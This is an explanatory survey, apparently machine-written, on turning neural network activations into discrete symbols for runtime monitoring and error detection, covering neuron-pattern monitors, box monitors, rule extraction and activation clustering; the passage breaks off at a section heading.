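# Turning neural network activations into discrete symbols for auditing and error detection

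## Why activations are hard to read, and what turning them into symbols means

Discretising a neural network's activations means replacing the long lists of numbers it computes with labels from a finite set. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Labels are easier to work with because a person or a program can count them, compare them and look for the ones that tend to accompany mistakes. Researchers were already doing this in the early 1990s, when they extracted finite-state machines (models with finitely many states and rules for moving between them) from small recurrent networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, treats that work as part of the field's history.

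Such a label is called a *symbol*, and it need not mean anything to a person. A *concept* is a category that a person can name, such as "tiger" or "praise". The procedure doesn't guarantee that each symbol matches one concept, and a network may also draw distinctions that people have no word for.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by weights learned in training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output number belongs to one neuron, and the full list of outputs for one input is the layer's activation. Language models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then produces an activation for every token.

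Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer has a further structure that matters for anyone who wants to read it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a *residual stream*: a running sum, one per token, that starts as the token's initial vector and to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while the layers known as MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each token separately. After layer L the stream holds

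h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output).

Layers pass information to each other only through this sum, the residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A model with 50 layers and a 5,000-dimensional stream produces 250 million stream values for a text of a thousand tokens, not counting the activations of neurons inside the layers.

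The individual coordinates of the stream also aren't special. If we rotated the whole space and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically, even though every coordinate had changed. Neurons inside an MLP layer are different because ReLU or a similar function acts on each one separately, which makes those axes matter. This difference affects which kinds of symbol make sense in each place.

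### Why one neuron seldom stands for one concept

An auditor could cope with the number of activations if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing. Some neurons do, but many more are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

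The best-known explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

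Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature present at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. The readings on the other two directions are negative, and a ReLU removes them. If features are rare, two of them seldom appear together, so the false readings do little harm and the network benefits from storing more features. High-dimensional spaces have far more room for this, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A single neuron then responds to many features.

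How far this account applies to large language models is unsettled. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis there, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Making a neuron binary does not by itself make it represent a single feature, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Their network has one binary neuron, and the data contain four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both features.

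### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Two existing tools come up constantly in this work. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero or positive. Training penalises both the distance between x and its rebuilt version and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features describe any given activation. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied a run with 4,096 features most closely. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* announcement lists some of these features, including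 ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. But Barez and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that many extracted features may be illusory, or may play no causal part in what the network does.

A *probe* is much simpler. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes activations as input and predicts a label somebody has supplied, such as whether a sentence is true. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. If a probe predicts the label accurately, the information is present in the activation, but the network may not use it to produce its answer. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and observing the output. A probe can also detect only what it has labels for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels, but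 someone has to interpret what it finds afterwards.

Neither tool produces symbols on its own. An autoencoder gives a finite list of features, but each feature has a continuous strength, and a probe typically gives a continuous score. Someone still has to choose the cutoffs that turn these values into symbols.

### Cutting the space into cells

A discretisation is a function q that maps any vector of d numbers to a symbol in a finite set S. It divides the space of possible activations into cells, one for each symbol it uses, and gives every activation in a cell the same symbol. Most methods in use belong to one of three families.

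*Thresholds* convert each neuron's value separately into a bit, which is 1 if the value exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The symbol is the resulting string of bits, or on/off pattern. With n neurons, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns.

In the *nearest cluster centre* method, a clustering algorithm sorts recorded activations into groups and gives each group a centre. Each new activation then gets the label of the closest centre.

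A *learned codebook* is also a list of vectors, and in its basic form it uses the same rule. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) defines the symbol for an activation z as the index k that minimises the distance ‖z − eₖ‖, where e₁ to e_K are the codebook's entries, or codes. The differences are mostly in how people obtain and use codebooks. Training adjusts the entries gradually. Some versions represent an activation as the sum of several codes, and in the work the Stanford AI Lab describes, the network learns to compute with those sums instead of its original activations.

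An example with two neurons shows how much the choice of method affects the result. Both neurons have a threshold of 0.5, and there are three cluster centres, A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.6, 0.6).

| Activation | On/off pattern | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 10 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 0.50 | A |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.22 | C |
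| (0.55, 0.55) | 11 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.07 | C |

Thresholding puts the activations (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4) in the same state. Grouping by nearest centre puts them in different states, with (0.7, 0.4) joining (0.55, 0.55) instead. Neither grouping is wrong, because the network computed three different vectors, and "the same state" has no meaning until someone chooses a method and its settings. Even with thresholding, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would change the pattern of (0.7, 0.4) to 11 and put it in a different state from (0.9, 0.2).

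Rotating the axes of the residual stream changes which coordinates exceed a threshold, so an on/off pattern of raw stream coordinates partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotation preserves distances, so labelling each activation by its nearest centre gives the same result as long as the centres are rotated too. Thresholds are better justified on MLP neurons or on the features of a sparse autoencoder.

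### What an auditor gains and loses

Turning activations into symbols produces records that ordinary tools can handle. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, while the index of one entry in a codebook of 1,024 takes 10. An auditor can keep these records for every input a system processes, count how often each symbol occurs, and check whether some symbol is more common before errors. Because the same symbol can recur, a statistical test can contradict a claim such as "these two clips put the network in the same state". The auditor can do all this without knowing what a symbol means. Liu points out that an index has no intrinsic meaning, and that any meaning must come from checking which conditions consistently lead to it.

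Useful symbols must also be coarse enough to recur, because even a finite set can be too large. A layer of 512 neurons, for example, has 2⁵¹² possible on/off patterns, about 10¹⁵⁴. If nearly every input produces a new pattern, there are few repeats to count.

Turning activations into symbols discards all variation within a cell. At a threshold of 0.5, the activations (0.51, 0) and (5, 0.49) both become 10, although the first neuron is nearly ten times as strong in the second case. Nearest-centre labels also hide how far an activation is from its centre. The activation (5, 0.49) is labelled A because A is the closest centre, but it lies about 4 units away, much further than anything in the table. The label alone makes this very strange activation look ordinary. To notice inputs that fit no cell well, an auditor can store the distance next to the label. This continuous number is the *reconstruction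 error*, the gap between the original activation and the version rebuilt from its symbol.

### The faults in view and how to score a detector

Researchers have used symbols to look for several kinds of fault. One is an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the data the network was trained on, such as a photograph of a street given to a classifier of handwritten digits. Another is a wrong classification of a familiar kind of input. A third is a manipulated image, which an attacker has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier fail. In language models, researchers have looked for false statements and for harmful output, which is text the developers never want the model to produce, such as instructions for an attack. Interest in evidence from inside language models has also grown because the reasoning they write out is becoming a less reliable guide to what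 they do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A detector for any of these faults scores each case and flags those above a cutoff the user chooses. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inputs are faulty, and that a detector flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of sound cases it flags, 95 out of 950, or 10%. Its *recall* is the share of faulty cases it flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are faulty, 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.43 here.

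F1 depends heavily on how common the fault is. On a test set with 500 faulty and 500 sound inputs, the same detector with the same rates would have an F1 of 0.84. Published evaluations often use balanced sets like this, but faults are rarely that common in deployment.

*AUROC* does not depend on the mix of faulty and sound cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Ties matter for symbols because a detector that looks only at a discrete label gives many cases the same score. If the detector in the example outputs only "flag" or "no flag", its AUROC is 0.85. AUROC also summarizes performance over every possible cutoff, including those that would produce too many false alarms to be useful, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor false-positive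 rate at the cutoff chosen for use.

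## Thresholding neurons: on/off patterns, alarms and rules

The images a car's camera takes on the road come without labels, so no program can check directly whether the car's classifier has mistaken a scooter for a car. It can only look for indirect signs of a mistake, and the classifier's own confidence is an unreliable one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, ran 10,000 pictures of clothing through a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability above 0.95.

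Thresholding reduces each neuron's activation to on or off. A monitor can then raise an alarm when the neurons near the output form an on/off pattern that never occurred in training for the predicted class.

### Storing the patterns of correct decisions

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor that uses neurons' on/off patterns. They pick a ReLU layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level properties of an image. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they record which neurons are on, meaning their output is above zero, and add this pattern to a set for that class. A digit classifier therefore has ten sets. When the network assigns a new image to class c, the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is in the set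 for c and raises an alarm if it is not.

An exact match is a strict demand, so the monitor can also accept near misses. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions at which they differ. Writing pat(x) for the pattern of an image x, Cheng and colleagues define

Z_c(0) = { pat(x) : x is a training image of class c that the network classifies as c }

Z_c(γ) = Z_c(γ − 1), plus every pattern at Hamming distance 1 from a pattern in it

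and call Z_c(γ) the γ-comfort zone of class c. Suppose that the layer has four neurons and that 1011 is the only pattern stored for a class. With γ = 1 the zone contains 1011, 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010. A new image with the pattern 0011 passes, because only its first bit differs from the stored pattern. An image with 0001 differs in the first and third bits, and the monitor flags it. With γ = 2 the zone would hold 11 of the 16 possible patterns, and 0001 would pass too.

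These zones grow fast. In a layer of 40 neurons, a single stored pattern adds 820 neighbours at γ = 2. Cheng and colleagues therefore store each zone in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges branches with the same outcome. To enlarge the zone by one step, the program lets each bit in turn take either value. From 1011 it gets –011, 1–11, 10–1 and 101–, which together cover exactly the five patterns above. A lookup follows one path through the graph, so it takes at most one step per neuron.

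Building the graph is harder, and the practical limit is around 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the class's score, measured by how much the score changes when a neuron's output changes. In the last layer before the output, this is the weight that connects the neuron to the class. According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a later group avoided the graph by storing the patterns as an array on a graphics processor, which compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel and counts the bits that differ.

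### How many mistakes the alarms catch

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested the monitor on two image classifiers. The first classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark, and was right on 98.81% of the validation images. They monitored a layer of 40 neurons in this network. The second distinguishes 43 kinds of German traffic sign and was right on 96.73% of the validation images. For this network, they monitored only the stop sign class, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

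| Classifier | γ | Share of images flagged | Share of flagged images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit classifier gets 1.19% of all images wrong, so at γ = 2 a flagged image is about 27 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. The last column gives precision, but recall can be calculated from the same figures. The network misreads 119 of 10,000 digits. At γ = 0 the monitor flags 766 images, including 82 of the misread ones, for a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 6.9%. At γ = 2 it flags 60 images, including 19 of the misread ones, which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4% but also lowers the recall to 16%.

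The traffic-sign results look better, but they seem to rest on very few cases. All eight percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images. In that sample, the monitor at γ = 3 would have flagged 11 images, six of which the network had misclassified. A 95% confidence interval for the proportion of flagged images that were misclassified is about 23% to 83%.

Cheng and colleagues choose γ by raising it step by step on labelled validation images until an unseen pattern is likely to mean a misclassification. This assumes that the validation images resemble the network's inputs in operation, but the monitor is most needed when they don't. For that case, they also suggest counting alarms over time. A rising share of unseen patterns indicates that the inputs have drifted away from the training data and that the network may need an update, even if no single alarm is reliable.

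When the monitor raises an alarm, it is certain that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within γ bits of the new one. Cheng and colleagues contrast this certainty with the probabilistic claims of statistical detectors, and expect it to make certification easier in safety-critical fields. However, neither an alarm nor its absence guarantees anything about whether the network's answer is right. At γ = 2, the network had read 41 of the 60 flagged digits correctly.

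### Ranges and boxes in place of bits

On/off bits discard how strongly each neuron activated. A monitor can keep some of this information by recording the smallest and largest values each neuron took on the training images, then raising an alarm when any neuron's value falls outside its range. Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.

Pattern monitors and box monitors each detect some activations that the other misses. If two neurons were never active together in training, and each reached values up to 5 while the other stayed at zero, the stored patterns are 10 and 01, and the box runs from 0 to 5 for both neurons. The activation (50, 0) has a familiar pattern but lies far outside the box. The activation (4, 4) lies inside the box, but its pattern, 11, is new. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) combines the two ideas by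 giving each neuron two bits, which record which of four intervals its value falls into. This makes the Hamming distance harder to interpret. If the intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, moving from the second to the third changes two bits, but moving from the first to the third changes only one.

Boxes also tend to contain a lot of empty space, as (4, 4) shows. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) follows earlier work in sorting the activations of each class into clusters and drawing a tight box around each cluster. It adds a second set of boxes around the activations of training images that the network wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor accepts a new activation if it falls only in a box of correct cases, marks it as uncertain if it falls in boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise.

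Their small worked example has two neurons. The correct cases of class 1 form two clusters, with boxes [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71]. The wrong cases lie in the box [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]. The monitor accepts a new input with activation (0.14, 0.13) because it falls in the first box, and rejects one with (0.58, 0.56) because it falls in none of them. Without clustering, a single box around all the correct cases would be [0.078, 0.79] × [0.062, 0.71]. This box would contain all the wrong cases, and the monitor would also accept (0.58, 0.56).

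The main decision is therefore how finely to cluster, and the "resolution" in the title measures the effect of that choice. Wu and colleagues cut each side of the single large box into as many equal slices as there are data points, then calculate the share of the resulting cells that the small boxes touch. In another of their examples, five points give 25 cells, and two small boxes cover seven of them, or 28%. The lower this coverage, the more empty space the clustering has removed. Clustering can be too fine, however, because a box built from a cluster with one member accepts only copies of that member.

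Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on a digit classifier, covering ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings. The test set consisted of 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. False alarms were rare, but the monitors missed a very large number of abnormal inputs. Finer clustering reduced the misses, but at very fine settings the monitors also began to reject normal digits. The monitors labelled few activations "uncertain", and finer clustering usually brought the number to zero. Wu and colleagues think this suggests that the network separates right from wrong decisions well, but they acknowledge that boxes around single activations could produce the same result. The last layer was the best to monitor for digits, while the fourth layer from the end was usually better for a clothing classifier. They know of no general rule that predicts the best layer.

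Boxes take little memory and computation because each needs only two numbers per neuron, and checking an activation takes one pass through the neurons. Building all 480 monitors took 2,473 seconds on a PC with 8 GB of memory, and testing them took 85 seconds. By contrast, Wu and colleagues note that a decision diagram of on/off patterns can exhaust 8 GB on a layer of only 84 neurons.

A box can also serve as the premise of a proof. In the scheme that Cheng and colleagues describe in their tutorial, verification software checks whether any activation inside the box leads to an output on a list of unsafe ones. It analyses only the layers after the monitored one, which is a far smaller problem than verifying the network from the pixels up. If the proof succeeds, the network cannot produce a listed output while the monitor raises no alarm, a guarantee that the plain alarm does not give. But the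 list can include only outputs that are unsafe whatever the image shows. It cannot cover misreading a 3 as an 8, because 8 is often the right answer.

### Ruling out alarms from small disturbances

When Cheng put such monitors on a vehicle on a laboratory race track, they gave too many false alarms. For example, slight changes in lighting over the day pushed some neurons over a threshold or out of a range although nothing was wrong. Enlarging the stored set with validation images did not solve the problem. Cheng considers even a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for driving.

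His solution is to replace each training activation with the range of values it could take under a small disturbance. He sets a bound Δ on how far each value may move, either at the pixels or at an intermediate layer, and calculates lower and upper limits for every monitored neuron. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and a training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.9. The result is 0.1, so an ordinary monitor with a threshold of zero stores a 1. If a and b can each shift by 0.1, the result can lie anywhere from 2 × 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. These limits fall on both sides of zero, so the robust monitor stores a dash, which accepts either bit. A range monitor instead widens its range to include both limits.

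This tolerance is better targeted than a Hamming distance. With γ = 2, any two bits may flip, including those of neurons far from their thresholds. The robust monitor allows only the flips that the calculation cannot rule out, but all of them may happen at once.

The monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm on a new input if some training image matches it to within Δ in every value at the layer where Δ applies. Inputs further away may or may not trigger an alarm. The guarantee prevents false alarms on inputs close to the training images, but it also covers malicious changes. If Δ applies to the pixels and an attacker changes a training image by no more than Δ per pixel, the monitor will not raise an alarm, even if the change alters the network's output. This kind of monitor is therefore unsuitable for detecting manipulated images whose changes are too small to see.

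On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. Cheng found that the robust version still detected dark conditions, a construction site and ice on the track roughly as often as the ordinary one. For a camera that takes ten images a second, false alarms would fall from one every 16 seconds on average to one every 80 seconds, which is still far too often for a car to brake each time. Some monitors raised no false alarms, but they hardly raised any warnings.

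How to choose among these designs is an open question. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues ends by noting that there is no rigorous method for developing and validating such detectors. They count their own demonstration among the bad examples, because the only unfamiliar inputs they tried on the digit classifier were pictures of clothing. Clothing looks nothing like a digit, so a monitor that rejects it may still accept a badly written letter.

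### Rules over a few neurons

A rule is more useful to an engineer than an alarm over 40 bits because it singles out the neurons that matter. In the 1990s, Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu extracted rules from small pruned networks. They clustered each hidden unit's activation values into a handful of discrete values, then wrote rules that linked the inputs to these values and the values to the output class.

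*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) is a tool that learns its rules with decision trees. It runs a set of images through the network, records one layer's activations as on/off bits or as numbers, and labels each image with a property, such as whether the network classified it correctly. A standard algorithm then builds a tree that tests one neuron against a cutoff at each branch. Every path that ends in a group of images with a single label becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 4 is on and neuron 13 is off, the classification is correct". Each rule therefore has no exceptions among the images used to build the tree, so only its performance on new images is informative.

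Gopinath and colleagues give three rules for a digit classifier as examples:

| What the rule predicts | Conditions | Training images covered | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correctly read 2 | 15 on/off bits | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| A correctly read 5 | 12 cutoffs on values | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| A misread digit | 7 cutoffs on values | 54 | 80% | 30% |

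An auditor would want the rule for misread digits, but it covers fewer than a third of the errors. A tree usually produces several rules for each label, so other rules can cover some of the rest.

Prophecy can pass a rule to Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. It finds the range of each pixel value and each activation across the training images that satisfy the rule, then uses Marabou to check whether any input within those ranges would get a different label. For the digit 5, the proof took 15 seconds. But this rule applies to the last layer, which has ten neurons, one per digit. It requires the value for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit on each of the other nine, so it nearly restates how the network picks its answer. Marabou could not finish the proof for the digit 2, whose rule applies to a hidden layer of 32 neurons. After 20 minutes, it had ruled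 out six of the nine other digits and had run out of time on the remaining three.

If a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again. Its last attempt covers only a single training image, for which the proof is certain to succeed but adds no information. Even a full proof establishes only what the network will answer within the region, not whether that answer is right, because no formula defines which images show a 5. Gopinath and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing. They could not prove that its predictions were accurate for every input that satisfied a rule, because the true noise level is unknown for most of those inputs. Instead, they checked whether the predictions stayed close to the range seen in training.

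To monitor a network in operation, Prophecy learns separate trees for several layers and combines their rules by majority vote. It outputs "correct" if a new image satisfies more rules for correct classification than for incorrect classification, "incorrect" if it satisfies fewer, and "uncertain" if there is a tie. Gopinath and colleagues found that running the stored trees directly, instead of searching through a list of rules, saved 69.59% of the time on average for image models. They did not measure how many errors the vote catches.

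Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. The task was to tell cars from trucks, using activations from one layer with 263,168 values per image. Growing the tree took 81 seconds. On new images, the main rule for correct classifications had a precision of 67% and a recall of 69%, and the rule for errors had a precision of 36% and a recall of 8%. These results suggest that the rules do no better than chance, although Gopinath and colleagues see potential in them. The reported percentages imply 149 test images, of which CLIP had classified 100 correctly and 49 incorrectly. Predicting that every image was classified correctly would therefore also give a precision of 67%. The rule for errors matched 11 images, of which four were errors, and about four would be expected by chance. With so many neurons to choose from and only 348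 training images, a tree can easily find cutoffs that separate correct from incorrect classifications by accident. CLIP's activations may still contain signs of error that a single tree grown on so few examples did not find.

### Logic programs from image filters

Each of Prophecy's rules covers one outcome. A more ambitious goal is a set of rules that can substitute for a large part of the network. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) pursue this in *ERIC* for convolutional networks. The basic units of these networks are kernels, small filters that slide across the image and respond wherever a certain local pattern appears. *ERIC* turns each kernel's response into a discrete value and learns a logic program that predicts the values in one layer from those in the layer before.

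The accuracy of these programs correlates with that of the original network, but they lose information, especially when Townsend and colleagues chain the approximations of several layers or discretise the lower layers. Some loss from chaining is expected, because each layer's rules work from bits that already contain small errors from the rules before them. In the last convolutional layer, the kernels that appear in the rules respond strongly to groups of similar images, and these groups divide a class into recognisable sub-classes. Townsend and colleagues describe this assessment as preliminary and qualitative, and see the program mainly as a guide to which kernels deserve a closer look.

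Two newer systems, both covered in Sawant and Krejčí's review, apply the same idea close to the output. NeSyFOLD thresholds the responses of the filters in the last convolutional layer, turning each training image into a row of bits. A rule-learning algorithm then converts these rows into a logic program that predicts the class. NeSyViT adapts this method to vision transformers, which have no such filters. It adds a layer trained to represent each image with few active neurons, and the rule learner uses the thresholded values of that layer's neurons.

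NeSyFOLD's bits come from filters the network already had, while NeSyViT's come from a layer trained for the purpose, so NeSyViT's rules tell an auditor about the modified model, not the original. In both systems the logic program makes the final decision, and a person can follow it exactly from the bits onward. The step from the image to the bits remains as opaque as before. A rule such as "bathroom if filter 12 is on and filter 40 is off" also means little until someone has worked out what the two filters respond to.

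### Attaching probabilities to intervals

All the methods so far give a pattern a yes-or-no status. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) estimates how probable the pattern is. It also replaces the individual neurons in each layer with a few directions that summarise how the layer's activations vary over the training set. These directions are computed with standard statistical methods such as principal component analysis. Because the data determine them, they do not depend on which neuron carries which part of the signal.

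An activation's position along each direction is a continuous number, and Berthier and colleagues divide its range into intervals. They can make the intervals equally wide, put an equal number of training images into each, or place the cuts where training images are scarce. Two more open-ended intervals cover values below and above those of all the training images. The symbol for a layer is the list of intervals the activation falls into, one per direction.

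A Bayesian network then links the layers. This is a table-based model of probabilities in which the chance of each interval depends on the intervals in the layer before. In one small example with two-valued variables, if the two variables of a hidden layer are 1 and 0, a certain output variable is 0 with a probability of 0.05. The probability of a whole input is a product of such entries:

P(x) = product, over all layers i and directions j, of P(interval of x at i, j | intervals of x at layer i − 1)

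The first layer has no previous layer, so the model uses the plain frequency of each interval. The proposed monitor flags an input as an outlier if P(x) = 0, which happens when some interval never occurred in training after the same combination in the previous layer. The monitor never flags a training image, because every training image has a nonzero probability. To detect a gradual change in the inputs, an auditor would rebuild the tables from recent data and compare them with the originals.

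The main drawback is the size of the tables. With five directions, each divided into four intervals, a layer has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, and every variable in the next layer needs a separate set of probabilities for each combination. Many combinations will have few or no training images. Berthier and colleagues accept this and keep the numbers of directions and intervals small.

They did not test the monitor. Their experiments use the tables to generate test images for two small digit classifiers, by altering existing digits so that their activations fall in intervals the test set rarely or never reached. Some of the altered digits changed the network's answer while staying close to the originals. Most of these appeared when the intervals included the two open-ended ones beyond the training values, so regions that training never reached seem to be good places to look for mistakes.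 But because the search deliberately targets those regions, its results don't show how often an ordinary input that lands there is misclassified, or how many inputs the monitor would flag wrongly.

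## Clustering activations in image classifiers to detect wrong, unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

Clustering assigns one label to a whole activation, whereas thresholds and intervals divide the range of each neuron or direction separately. Jung Lee has worked on clustering for image classifiers since 2019, later with Sujith Vijayan. In their fullest study, they try to detect wrong answers, unfamiliar objects and manipulated images, the same faults that the on/off monitors are meant to detect.

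### Libraries and maps of activations

*Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks* (Lee, 2019) builds libraries of example activations from a classifier's layers. A program runs the training images through the classifier and compares each activation in a layer with those already in that layer's library, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the best match falls below a threshold θ, the program adds the activation to the library. For example, with θ = 0.8 and only (1, 0) in the library, (0.9, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.98 and is not added, but (0, 1) has a similarity of 0 and is added.

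The next step links entries to classes. In one more pass through the training images, the program gives each entry a weight for every class:

W(entry, class) = sum over training images of g(h) × O, where g(h) = exp(−(1 − h) / 0.01)

Here h is the similarity between the image's activation and the entry, and O is 1 for the class the network chose and −1 for all others. The function g falls from 0.37 at a similarity of 0.99 to less than 0.01 at 0.95, so only activations almost identical to an entry have much effect on its weights. For a new image, the program combines the weights of the few most similar entries and picks the class with the highest total. Lee found that this predicts the network's answers reliably for handwritten digits and slightly less well for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

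Each layer has its own library, so the predictions from different layers can disagree. Lee expected manipulated images to cause more disagreement, and measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between the class probabilities predicted from each pair of layers. On 200 normal and 200 manipulated CIFAR-10 images, this measure gave AUROCs generally above 0.7, which is well above guessing but too low for reliable detection.

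Lee and Vijayan (2023), in *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models*, replaced the growing library with a self-organising map, a grid of units, usually 20 by 20, that each hold one vector. During training, each activation pulls the closest unit and its neighbours towards it, so nearby units end up with similar vectors. They trained the maps on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Images of the same class activated units close together, especially in deep layers. Misclassified images tended to activate units further from the centre of their class, which suggested that cluster labels could help to detect errors.

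### From an object in a photograph to nine symbols

A photograph of a tiger by a river produces activations for both the tiger and the river, and clustering the whole layer would mix them. Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, therefore use only the part of the image that contains the object. They chose 78 ImageNet classes from 13 broader groups, such as fish, primates and trucks, and took 200 training images of each. They kept the images that the network classified correctly and processed them in five steps:

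1. A segmentation model, which finds objects named in words, draws a box around the class that the network predicted. The program crops the image to this box and to four larger ones, and runs all the crops through the network. It keeps the box only if the original prediction appears among the five new ones.
2. The program takes the part of a layer's output that corresponds to the box and pools it into a 3-by-3 grid. At each of the nine positions it collects one number per channel. The last block of ResNet18, a widely used classifier, has 512 channels, so each region gives nine activations of 512 numbers.
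3. It discards activations whose values all lie below the layer's average. Without this step, the most prominent cluster centre would be a vector of zeros.
4. An algorithm called UMAP compresses each remaining activation to three numbers, trying to keep neighbours close together.
5. X-means, a version of k-means clustering that chooses the number of clusters itself, groups the compressed activations. It weighs how well the clusters fit against a penalty for having more of them. Each cluster centre is a symbol.

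Every region therefore has nine symbols per layer, and Lee and Vijayan repeated the procedure for four layers of each network. X-means found the following numbers of symbols, with a maximum of 1,000:

| Layer | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 967 | 837 | 895 |
| 2 | 940 | 992 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

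Ten of the 16 counts are at the maximum, including all those for layers 3 and 4. The cap determined the counts for these layers, so they aren't evidence of how many distinct states the network has. Lee and Vijayan kept the cap where it was because many symbols occurred with the same classes and could be merged. They also interpret the counts as a sign that activations become more alike in deeper layers. This is puzzling, because more clusters ordinarily suggest more variety, and their 2023 study concluded that the deep layers are more diverse.

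UMAP can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. It places a new activation near the training activations that resemble it most, even if the resemblance is poor. An activation unlike anything in training can therefore land close to a cluster centre, which weakens the distance check that usually accompanies a nearest-centre label.

### The count table and the expected symbol score

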